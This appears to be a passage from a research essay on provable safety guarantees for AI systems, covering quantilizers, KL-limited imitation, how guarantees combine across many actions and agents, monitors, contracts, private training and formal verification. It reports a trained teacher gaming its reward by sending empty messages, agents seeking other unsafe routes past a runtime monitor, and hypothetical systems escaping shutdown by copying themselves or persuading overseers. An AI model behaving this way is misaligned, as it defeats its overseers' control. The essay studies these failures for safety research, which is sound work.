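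Suppose, for example, that half of a central banker's ordinary decisions do great good and the other half do great harm, for reasons that no score captures. The benefits and harms cancel out on average, so she looks like a safe baseline. But the 1% of her decisions with the highest scores might all be harmful. The inequality still holds because it counts her harms without subtracting her benefits, but the limit it sets, 100 times those harms, is too high to be reassuring. MIRI also mentions this weakness.

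Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which a player could score well without doing the intended task. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but got points for leaning forward. In another, a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its score, exploited the flawed scoring in all three games. Quantilizers did better at the intended tasks. They were clearly better than plain imitation of the human players only at hopping, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse at the other two games. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, and even there it didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers were approximations trained on a limited number of demonstrations.

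### When the baseline is itself a learned model

Nobody can write down the probability that a careful human would take each possible action. In practice, developers train a model to predict human behaviour and use the model as the baseline. They then typically limit a different quantity from the quantilizer's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a))

Here π is the new policy and β is the baseline. The logarithm of π/β has the same form as the privacy loss. A quantilizer limits the largest value of this logarithm, whereas the KL divergence is its average over the new policy's actions.

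A limit on the largest loss can be much stricter than the same limit on the average loss. Suppose the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of taking some action. A quantilizer with a largest loss of 4.6 takes that action at most one time in 10,000, but a policy with an average loss of 4.6 can take it about 38% of the time. Limiting the average loss, which is the KL divergence, is still better than limiting the plain difference between probabilities, which amounts to differential privacy with ε = 0 and a positive δ. Any finite KL limit rules out actions that the baseline never takes, whereas a limit of 0.01 on the difference between probabilities lets a system take such an action 1% of the time, even if it is catastrophic.

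A learned baseline loses that last advantage. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple case. Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes the backups, but a model that imitates her gives deletion a probability of 0.5% because it has seen limited data. The model is still an excellent imitation by the usual measure, which averages over what the engineer does and is barely affected by what she never does. Yet a policy identical to the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the engineer. Quantilizers have the same problem. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is under the baseline, so one built on this model could delete the backups half the time, while one built on the engineer's actual behaviour would never delete them.

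Their main theorem shows that better imitation need not solve this. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, written ξ, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Let U be the score that the system maximises, and let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first day of a new decade. Once E occurs, for any target score v below the best possible, there is a policy π that beats v and satisfies

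KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))

This is measured in bits and covers the whole remaining life of the system. K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, d is a small constant, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, h.

The proof pairs every hypothesis of the form "the engineer behaves like this" with another, "the engineer behaves like this until E happens, and then maximises U". The second needs a slightly longer program, so it starts with less weight. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can separate them. If the extra length is 20 bits, the imitator must therefore give at least a one-in-a-million weight to the possibility that the engineer will start maximising U. Switching to this behaviour uses at most 20 bits of a system's allowance, or about 14 in the units of ε, and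 uses them only once. The system can imitate her faithfully until E happens and keep its whole allowance for the switch.

More data helps very little, because the right-hand side doesn't depend on the amount of data. A longer history only uses up some of the simple events that could serve as E, and another always comes soon. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

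### The silent teacher

The ideal imitator can't be built, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model. They had Mixtral, a language model with public weights, play a student in a written conversation. A second system, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Conversations ended at 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

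The teacher's baseline was Mixtral's prediction of what a teacher would write. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (the units of ε) for the whole conversation, and built the network so that it could not exceed it. They trained three teachers with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had hardly learned to earn rewards.

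With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty answer from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many such answers fit into one conversation when the messages are empty. The teacher used much of its budget on its first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more empty messages, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher could only partly carry out this strategy, but it used nearly all its budget trying.

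GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations and preferred the unmodified Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same budget, silence was about as common or more common, even though the divergence per token had fallen. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token would miss this.

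A budget of 10 nats would allow a teacher to always behave in a way that the baseline does in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations Mixtral was trained on contains a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the teacher stayed within its budget relative to the model but exceeded it relative to the people the model had learned from.

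The experiment supports part of the theory by showing a trained system using its budget to move an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would rarely show. It doesn't show that the highest-scoring policies are generally simple, which the theorem also relies on. The model was weak by today's standards, and the behaviour it produced, a teacher being rude, was far from catastrophic. Still, the failure looks hard to avoid with this kind of baseline, because a good predictor should be unsure what people would do in situations it has never seen, and a system that maximises a score has an incentive to seek out those situations.

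### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy is a pessimistic imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses put the engineer's chance of deleting the backups at 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the demonstrator chooses the action instead.

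If the true description of the demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates the probability of anything she might do. Any policy close to the imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator. This also fixes the quantilizer, because 100 times an underestimate is at most 100 times the true probability. With a suitable definition of "plausible", the true description remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ, for any small δ the designers choose.

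The probability that the imitator asks for help approaches zero over time, because the sum of the cubes of these probabilities is finite. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a 2020 paper on a related design, has a similar result for an agent with a human mentor. The agent asks for help less and less, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The paper supports the further claim that the agent would do much better than its mentor only with an informal argument and one toy example.

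The main drawback is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator, even approximately, for a large model. One could instead train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns to an action, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same hypothesis. A person also has to be available to answer the imitator's queries, and some situations require action before anyone can respond.

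### Recent methods and what they assume

Other researchers accept having to define harm to get methods that run on real systems. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy and a record of the losses it caused. To estimate a new policy's losses, the method weights each recorded loss by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking that action to the safe policy's. It then looks for the loosest cap on this ratio that keeps expected loss below a level the user has chosen. The search starts from the strictest cap and includes a correction for limited data. The system enforces the cap by rejecting some of the actions it proposes.

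Measuring losses can allow the new policy much more freedom than assuming the worst case. If the safe policy's average loss is 0.1% and the user accepts 5%, a quantilizer-style bound lets the new policy make any action up to 50 times as likely as the safe policy does. Records showing that the actions it makes more likely are harmless could justify a higher limit. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate caution improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on impossible designs. The proof assumes that the reference policy is safe, that losses are bounded and observable, and that the environment responds to actions as it did before. The assumption that losses are observable fits deception poorly, because an overseer doesn't observe the lies that succeed.

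*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the baseline as a fallback for robots that learn by trial and error. Before each action, the system adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come if it takes the action and then hands control to the safe policy. If the total would reach the budget, the safe policy takes over immediately instead. With high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every round of learning. The guarantee requires a policy that stays safe under every plausible model of the robot's surroundings, known limits on how abruptly those surroundings can respond, and well-behaved random noise. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot arm but hard to defend for a system that negotiates with people.

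Both guarantees concern averages. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the same standard definition of safety, notes that this definition does not limit the cost of individual runs. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is an average of 1 per run, a robot that crashes once in 100 runs is within budget.

For language models, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) analyses a method close to the best-of-100 rule. The system draws several answers from a reference model, scores each for usefulness minus a penalty for harm, and favours those with high scores. With 100 answers, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, as before. The analysis assumes that the learned scores are accurate on average over the reference model's answers. Selection can make the average error up to 100 times larger, because the system may favour the answers whose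 scores are wrong.

### Who or what could serve as the baseline?

For **catastrophic action**, the natural baseline is human conduct, since people make billions of decisions a day and have not yet caused their own extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced systems trained only to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. Several of those arguments involve a part of the imitator that starts to pursue its own aims. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that this is likely, because a model that imitates human decisions well has probably learned something like human planning, and a planner with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous.

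A separate objection is that human conduct is weak evidence about how to use abilities no human has had. Nobody has data on what an ordinary person would do after suddenly gaining the power to dominate everyone else, and some people would surely abuse it. One reply is that imitation is unlikely to produce such powers. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people imitated. This limit makes the baseline more trustworthy but the system less useful, and developers mostly want to add selection or reinforcement to get past human level. The further past it they go, the fewer precedents there are. A human baseline seems sound for answering customers or reviewing contracts, where there are millions of examples, and close to meaningless for running a thousand laboratories at once.

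For **deception**, human advisers are an awkward baseline because they sometimes deceive. If a good adviser seriously misleads her client in one report out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so in one out of ten. A silent baseline never deceives, but it gives every message a probability of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the system could never speak. Silence can only serve as a baseline for the accuracy of the overseer's beliefs, which again requires a measure of distortion.

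For **shutdown**, it helps that a quantilizer never does anything its baseline has zero probability of doing. Programmers can write a baseline by hand that always stops when someone presses the button. Its probability of carrying on is zero, so the quantilizer's is too, and the relative guarantee becomes absolute. Human conduct would be a worse baseline, since people often resist dismissal and nearly always resist death, and a model trained on their writing will give resistance some probability. However, the handwritten rule covers only what happens after the press. A system could also avoid shutdown by copying itself elsewhere the week before, or by persuading its overseers that they don't need the button. To rule those out, the baseline has to specify how a trustworthy system behaves before the press as well.

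## Do safety guarantees add up over many actions and many systems?

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the baseline. That limit covers a single choice, but an AI agent that maintains software may make hundreds of choices in one job, and a company may run thousands of agents at once.

### One quantilizer, many decisions

Suppose a system makes k decisions in a row and quantilizes each one separately. Its probability for a whole sequence of actions is the product of its probabilities for each action, given what came before. Each of these is at most 1/q times the baseline's, so

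Q(a₁, …, a_k) ≤ (1/q)^k · D(a₁, …, a_k)

With q = 0.01 and ten decisions, the factor is 10²⁰.

No proof can improve on this bound in the worst case. Suppose a disaster takes ten particular steps, and a careful human takes each of them 1% of the time. She takes all ten with probability 10⁻²⁰, so eight billion people who each made ten such decisions every second would cause the disaster about once every 400 years. If those steps get the highest scores, the quantilizer takes all ten with certainty.

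The factor grows this fast only for harm that depends on a combination of actions. If a system writes 1,000 unrelated letters and each typing error does its own small damage, the total expected damage is still at most 100 times the baseline's. For catastrophes, it seems unsafe to assume that all harm is separate in this way, even when each choice has little freedom. If the baseline tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell a share, a system that may double the probability of either choice can determine every trade. It can therefore produce any sequence of 100 trades, though the baseline would produce that sequence with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Aloni Cohen's copyright counterexample leaked a book through slightly biased coin tosses in much the same way.

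A designer who wants a total factor of 2 over 1,000 decisions has to set q to 2^(−1/1000), or about 0.9993. The system then drops only the worst 0.07% of the baseline's actions at each decision. If scores follow a bell curve, this raises its average score by 0.0024 standard deviations per decision, so in practice the system imitates the baseline.

### Why the losses don't cancel

Under advanced composition, the total privacy loss from repeated private data releases grows only with roughly the square root of the number of releases, because positive and negative losses partly cancel. Blanc and colleagues made this kind of slower growth one of their axioms.

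This reduction doesn't apply to a quantilizer. It multiplies the baseline's probability by exactly 1/q for every action it might take, except one on the borderline, so the loss, which is the logarithm of that ratio, is ln(1/q) whichever of the other actions it draws. At q = 0.01, the loss is 4.6 after one decision and 46 after ten.

Designers can recover some of the saving by penalising the average log-ratio instead of the largest. According to *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's baseline probability by e^(score/γ) and rescales, where γ sets the weight of the penalty. Low-scoring actions then have negative log-ratios, and over many decisions the positive and negative ones partly cancel.

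If scores follow a bell curve and the total factor is limited to 2 over 1,000 decisions, this policy can gain about 4.5 standard deviations in total, compared with 2.4 for the quantilizer. But it must be allowed to exceed that factor with a small probability δ, here one in a million, which may be as large as the risk of catastrophe that the guarantee was meant to limit.

### Choosing a whole plan at once

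A factor of 2 allows a much higher score if the system makes its 1,000 decisions together. The system ranks complete plans by score, keeps the top-scoring plans that together make up half the baseline probability, and picks one of those at random. The factor then applies only once. The table assumes that the scores of separate decisions are independent, follow a bell curve and add up.

| Decisions chosen together | Number of choices | q for each choice | Total gain, in standard deviations of one decision |
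|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9993 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.933 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |

A baseline over plans is hard to find. Records of human work contain many examples of single steps but rarely the same thousand-step plan twice, and a plan also has to cover how the system will respond to events. Language models are an existing candidate because they assign a probability to any long text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. However, their errors also multiply, so a model that overestimates the probability of each step in a bad thousand-step plan by 1% overestimates the probability of the whole plan by a factor of about 21,000.

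Cohen and colleagues gave their silent teacher a single budget for a whole conversation, and the teacher used much of it on its first few empty messages. Their warning concerned a common practice. They noted in 2024 that developers kept all the leading language models close to a purely predictive base model.

A plan-level limit also applies to good outcomes. If a research team following its usual habits has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a certain cure, a quantilizer that chooses a whole plan with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. A reply in the forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* argues that people want such a system to do something unlikely, so they can't also restrict it to likely things. Chaining 100 actions from the top 1% can take a system well beyond what people do, but then the guarantee no longer holds. The factor of 10²⁰ that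 ruins the stepwise guarantee would also make a stepwise system useful for finding cures.

### Failure rates over millions of actions

A guarantee can also be a plain probability of failure, with no baseline. Such probabilities combine by the union bound, which limits the chance of at least one failure:

Pr[F₁ or F₂ or … or F_k] ≤ Pr[F₁] + Pr[F₂] + … + Pr[F_k]

The sum of the individual failure probabilities is never lower than the probability of at least one failure, whether or not the failures are independent. It can be higher because it counts an outcome with two failures twice.

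With a failure rate of one in a million per action, the bound on the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% for 1,000 actions. For a million actions, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing, though the true chance would be about 63% if failures were independent. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and a regulator wants at most a 1% chance of any catastrophic failure in a year, the failure rate per action has to be below about 3 in a trillion. To confirm that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300 years of its traffic without a failure.

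The union bound helps only if each probability is right for the situation the agent is in. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) restates a classic result about imitation learning. An agent errs with probability ε per step in familiar situations, but one slip may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it errs at every later step. A slip at step t of T can then cause T − t further mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can reach about εT²/2 instead of εT. With ε at one in a million and T = 1,000, that is 0.5 expected mistakes instead of 0.001.

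Blocking bad actions one at a time may not make a long series of actions safe. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found that runtime monitors, which check actions as the agent proposes them, give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. A monitor that tracks earlier actions can require an agent to verify a customer's identity before opening her records, but it can't check actions the agent hasn't yet proposed.

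In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of two open-weight models on simulated transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept looking for other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give this result their lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated it. The failures weren't all dangerous, since they include tasks that got stuck without doing harm.

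### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Two systems that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this in a model where each system has a set of capabilities, and rules determine which capabilities unlock others. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never unlocks a forbidden one.

His counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and a single rule that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. A system with only u₁ is safe, and so is a system with only u₂, but the two systems together can reach f. For example, if one robot can open an airlock's inner door and another can open its outer door, together they can open both and let the air out, though neither could do so alone.

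This kind of failure can happen only if some capability needs at least two others to unlock it. If every capability needed only one other, anything two systems could reach together would already be within reach of one of them.

Spera's theorem shows that one property, a component being unable to reach f alone, need not hold once components are combined. He deliberately kept the counterexample minimal, and he acknowledges that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. But he goes too far in concluding that developers who check components one by one and then combine them have no formal guarantee for the whole, however carefully they design the parts. Other properties do hold after combination, including differential privacy, which each of Alice's two hospitals could check for its own release without knowing about the other.

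Spera also measured how often tasks involve joint conditions. Of 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities together. Most such steps are presumably harmless. In his example, a travel agent needs a customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can work out the best price. The figure shows that joint conditions are common, which is some reason to worry about combinations, but it doesn't measure danger. For one of the benchmarks, an automatic rule found the dependencies and people checked a tenth of the records. Tests on two more benchmarks were still pending. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers his method.

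The method is to pool the capabilities of all the systems, apply the rules until nothing new appears, and look for anything forbidden. This is simple and fast, even for long lists of rules. (Spera also claims that deciding whether a set is a *smallest* unsafe combination is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. This is almost certainly wrong, because one can decide it by running his own fast check on the set and then again with each member left out.) Finding the rules is harder, because a missing rule makes a dangerous combination look safe.

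### Contracts between components

Engineers have an older method for combining parts, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component has a contract that guarantees how it will behave if an assumption about its surroundings holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service provides valid authorisation information. If the policy service's own contract guarantees valid information, the two contracts together imply that refunds stay within the limit.

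Each airlock robot could have a contract to open its door only while the other door is shut. This prevents the counterexample unless both robots check at the same moment, in which case each finds the other door shut and opens its own. Because each robot's guarantee depends on the other's, the proof has to work forward in time, relying at each step only on what has already happened, and the contracts need a rule about which robot goes first.

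Engineers can check each component against its own contract and then prove a property of the whole system, which counters Spera's broad conclusion. But this works here only because someone knew that having both doors open was dangerous and wrote that down.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attaches probabilities to contracts. In its example, a language model directs a robot in a care home. One layer of software checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the rules, another checks that the surroundings are a kind the robot can safely work in, and a third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption for the next.

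If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, by the union bound. The exact probability is the chance that the first layer holds, times the chance that the second holds if the first does, times the chance that the third holds if both do. Neither calculation assumes independence. If every probability used in them is 99%, the union bound gives at least 97% and the product gives about 97.03%. For a chain of 100 components, the union bound gives a lower bound of 0 and the product gives about 37%.

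Bensalem and colleagues present another formula as a lower limit on safety, but it overstates safety if all three layers can fail at once. It adds the chances that two layers fail together to the first bound. Suppose a single flaw makes all three layers fail 10% of the time, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The formula then gives a 100% chance of safety, but the true chance is 90%. This is a realistic worry because, as they point out, several layers may rely on the same language model.

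They leave multi-agent systems as an open problem. Their contracts check whether a plan has a human's authority but don't cover messages from other agents, so they propose another layer that would trace every instruction back to a verified person. Dantas and colleagues compare seven tools for verifying or controlling agents, and only one addresses multi-agent safety even partially.

### What a shared safety budget would need

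A data holder can set a total ε, subtract each release's ε from it, and stop releasing data when none is left. A regulator might want to do the same for AI, for instance by allowing a company a 1% chance of catastrophe per year across all its agents.

A shared safety budget would have to measure every action in the same quantity. The probability of catastrophe is an obvious candidate, because the union bound lets a regulator add up the probabilities for individual actions to get an upper limit on the total. But it is unclear how much risk to assign to each action when the harm comes from a combination. Opening one airlock door is harmless if the other stays shut and disastrous if it doesn't. Differential privacy avoids this problem by measuring each release by the most it could reveal about one person in combination with anything else an attacker might know. The same rule for actions would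 exclude almost anything useful, since almost any useful action could complete some disaster that others had prepared. A quantilizer's ln(1/q) adds up exactly, but a shared budget in those units needs a baseline for what all the systems do jointly, which is even harder to find than a baseline for one system's plans.

**Common causes** of failure would make the total misleading. Copies of an AI model share their flaws, whereas each differentially private release uses independent noise. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 trading agents, each a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and a human trader sells everything on a given morning 1% of the time. Each agent may be up to 100 times as likely as the human to take any action, so it can sell everything with certainty and stay within its own limit. If the agents all use the same score, they may all sell on the same morning. The probability that 1,000 independent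 human traders would do so is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

The union bound still holds when failures have a common cause, but it only limits the chance of at least one failure, so it doesn't distinguish a thousand small accidents spread over a year from a thousand on one day. Common causes are a bigger problem for backup systems, because their designers often assume that failures are independent. If two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions, both will miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one in 100 if they have identical blind spots. Using different models helps, though Bensalem and colleagues expect some correlation to remain because leading models share much of their training data.

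Finally, someone has to keep a running total of the risk. A data holder can track total privacy loss because every query to her data goes through her. No single party handles every action by AI systems, since agents from different companies act in the same markets and on the same networks. A developer who replaces a model also has to estimate every failure probability again.

Running out of budget would also have different consequences. A data holder who has used up her ε can stop publishing without exposing anyone. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database might do more harm than one that carries on, so enough of the budget would have to be held in reserve for the agent to stop safely.

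## Can a proof cover what an AI system does in the world?

A safety budget adds up guarantees about individual systems, so someone must first prove those guarantees. Proofs of differential privacy don't depend on facts about the world, and they hold even when the algorithm trains a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

### Private training

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to reduce the network's error on that example. It then uses the average gradient to adjust the weights. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and nobody has a useful general limit on how much that example can affect the final weights.

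Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore limited each example's influence during training. Their method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), repeats these steps:

1. Pick examples at random, each with the same small probability q.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately. If it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is called clipping.
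3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, divide by the expected batch size, and update the weights.
4. Add the step's privacy cost to a running account.

Clipping gives the sum a sensitivity of C, whatever the network. Suppose C is 3, σ is 4 and a batch has about 600 examples. The noise in each averaged number then has a standard deviation of 0.02, while no single example can move the average by more than 0.005. The noise hides any one example, but a pattern that hundreds of examples share can still show up in the average.

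Each step is differentially private, so composition covers the whole run. Random selection also helps, because most steps don't use Alice's example. With q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, training uses each example about 100 times. Advanced composition then gives a total ε of 9.34, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about 11,000. Abadi and colleagues tracked the distribution of the privacy loss more closely and proved an ε of 1.26, which lowers that factor to about 3.5.

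The theorem is about the training procedure, so nobody has to inspect or explain the finished weights. It holds even against an attacker who has those weights, knows how the training works and controls every training example except the one being protected. It doesn't show that the model works well, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the added noise often reduces accuracy noticeably.

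DP-SGD also provides a modest safety guarantee. Suppose a saboteur slips one example into the training data, hoping to give the model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. At ε = 1.26, the chance that training produces a model with the trigger is at most 3.5 times the chance without that example, plus δ. The developer doesn't need to know what the trigger is or how to detect it. But if the saboteur adds ten examples, the bound given by the group privacy rule guarantees nothing at these settings.

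### Proofs that need a world model

DP-SGD limits the influence of training data on a model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, a specification and a verifier to limit what a model does in the world. They want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

Their verification also doesn't require understanding the AI system. In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust. The verifier proves that the Rust program does the same as the C program and has none of the security flaws on a given list. The world model only has to describe which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A bad translation fails the check whether the language model made the error by accident or on purpose.

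Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a medical agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model would have to describe the human body and the environmental causes of disease. By their formula, if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only about 37%.

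Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about starting conditions. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal asks for something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. His example is recently discovered RNA that assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, for reasons nobody really understands. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't see it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

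The dispute is partly about what the proofs should cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesizer can check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof that it always does so would cover its software and hardware. That proof wouldn't show whether a sequence missing from the list is dangerous, which is a question about biology.

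Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the general objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but still valid. It can also list a range of things a person might do instead of predicting one, and the verifier can check them all. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

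Making assumptions explicit is a real advantage. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because a plan needs only one route to work, while a safety proof has to cover every route. And if the model allows for everything people might do with a piece of advice, hardly any useful advice will pass. The critics seem right about general-purpose assistants, and the proponents seem right about code, chips and simple controllers.

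Practical work has moved towards software. ARIA, a UK government agency that funds ambitious research, started a programme called Safeguarded AI under David Dalrymple in 2024. The aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway.

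Nora Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and confirmed that £18 million meant for machine learning would go to verification tools instead. The programme ends in late 2027 and has £59 million in total. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million of this supports eight projects testing whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes.

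These reasons concern politics and the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that the original method failed. But it means the programme now concentrates on areas where world models are small. seL4, a verified operating system kernel, is a good precedent. It withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the proving, so people would mainly check the specifications and assumptions. One specification she mentions is an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Like differential privacy, this is a relative guarantee, but it is harder to prove because the comparison depends on facts about the world.

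### Harm bounds when nobody knows which model is right

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a harm bound that doesn't depend on choosing one world model. The system keeps many theories of the world and uses Bayes' rule to update the weight of each as data arrive. Before an action, it calculates the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible, and it blocks the action if the highest of these probabilities is above a threshold. The pessimistic imitator applied the same idea to predictions of human behaviour.

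A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let P* be the true theory's initial weight. If α is less than δ · P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never underestimates the probability of harm from any action.

The proof uses the fact that, if data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's weight never rises on average. This reciprocal starts at 1/P*, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δP*) is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight therefore stays above δP*, which is more than α. The true theory then always counts as plausible, so the highest estimate cannot be lower than the true one.

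Two premises are hard to meet. The true theory has to be among those the system considers, and the designer has to know roughly how much weight it had at the start to choose α. If the starting weight halves with every extra bit in a theory's description, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its starting weight P* is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so theories with almost no support can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simple game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average payoffs, and any payoff above a limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The system considered 1,024 theories of the payoffs, all equally likely at first, so a guarantee with δ = 10% requires an α below about 0.0001. With α close to zero, the system blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. Explosions were common with α close to one,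 because the system blocked few actions. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler system that averaged the theories' estimates.

The limit applied to each action separately, so the risk still built up over a game. With the threshold at 10%, the agent often died even when the guardrail used the true probabilities, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

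The method offers an attractive defense against one kind of deception, tampering with records. Suppose one theory predicts when harm *occurs* and another predicts when someone *records* it. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, so both probably remain plausible if α is small enough. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the system can block the first attempt to tamper. A system that had settled on the theory about records would not classify that attempt as harmful.

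Nobody can calculate the weights exactly for realistic theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate them. One remaining problem they list is that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the estimator gets wrong. The guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of a network that nobody understands, a dependence that DP-SGD avoids.

### "Almost surely safe" text

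One existing safety guarantee for language models depends on a learned measure of harm. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, which steers a model's answers without retraining it. A separate cost model scores how harmful the text is so far. Each answer starts with a harm budget, and the system subtracts these costs as the text grows. In the theory, an answer that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

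The safety theorem follows almost immediately. A policy with any chance of using up the budget would have an infinite expected cost. So if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it avoids using up the budget "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability one.

Unlike this ideal, the working program uses a large penalty instead of an infinite one, and it searches a limited number of possible continuations, with no guarantee of finding the best policy. With Alpaca-7B, a language model without safety training, 91.04% of answers stayed within budget, compared with all answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training.

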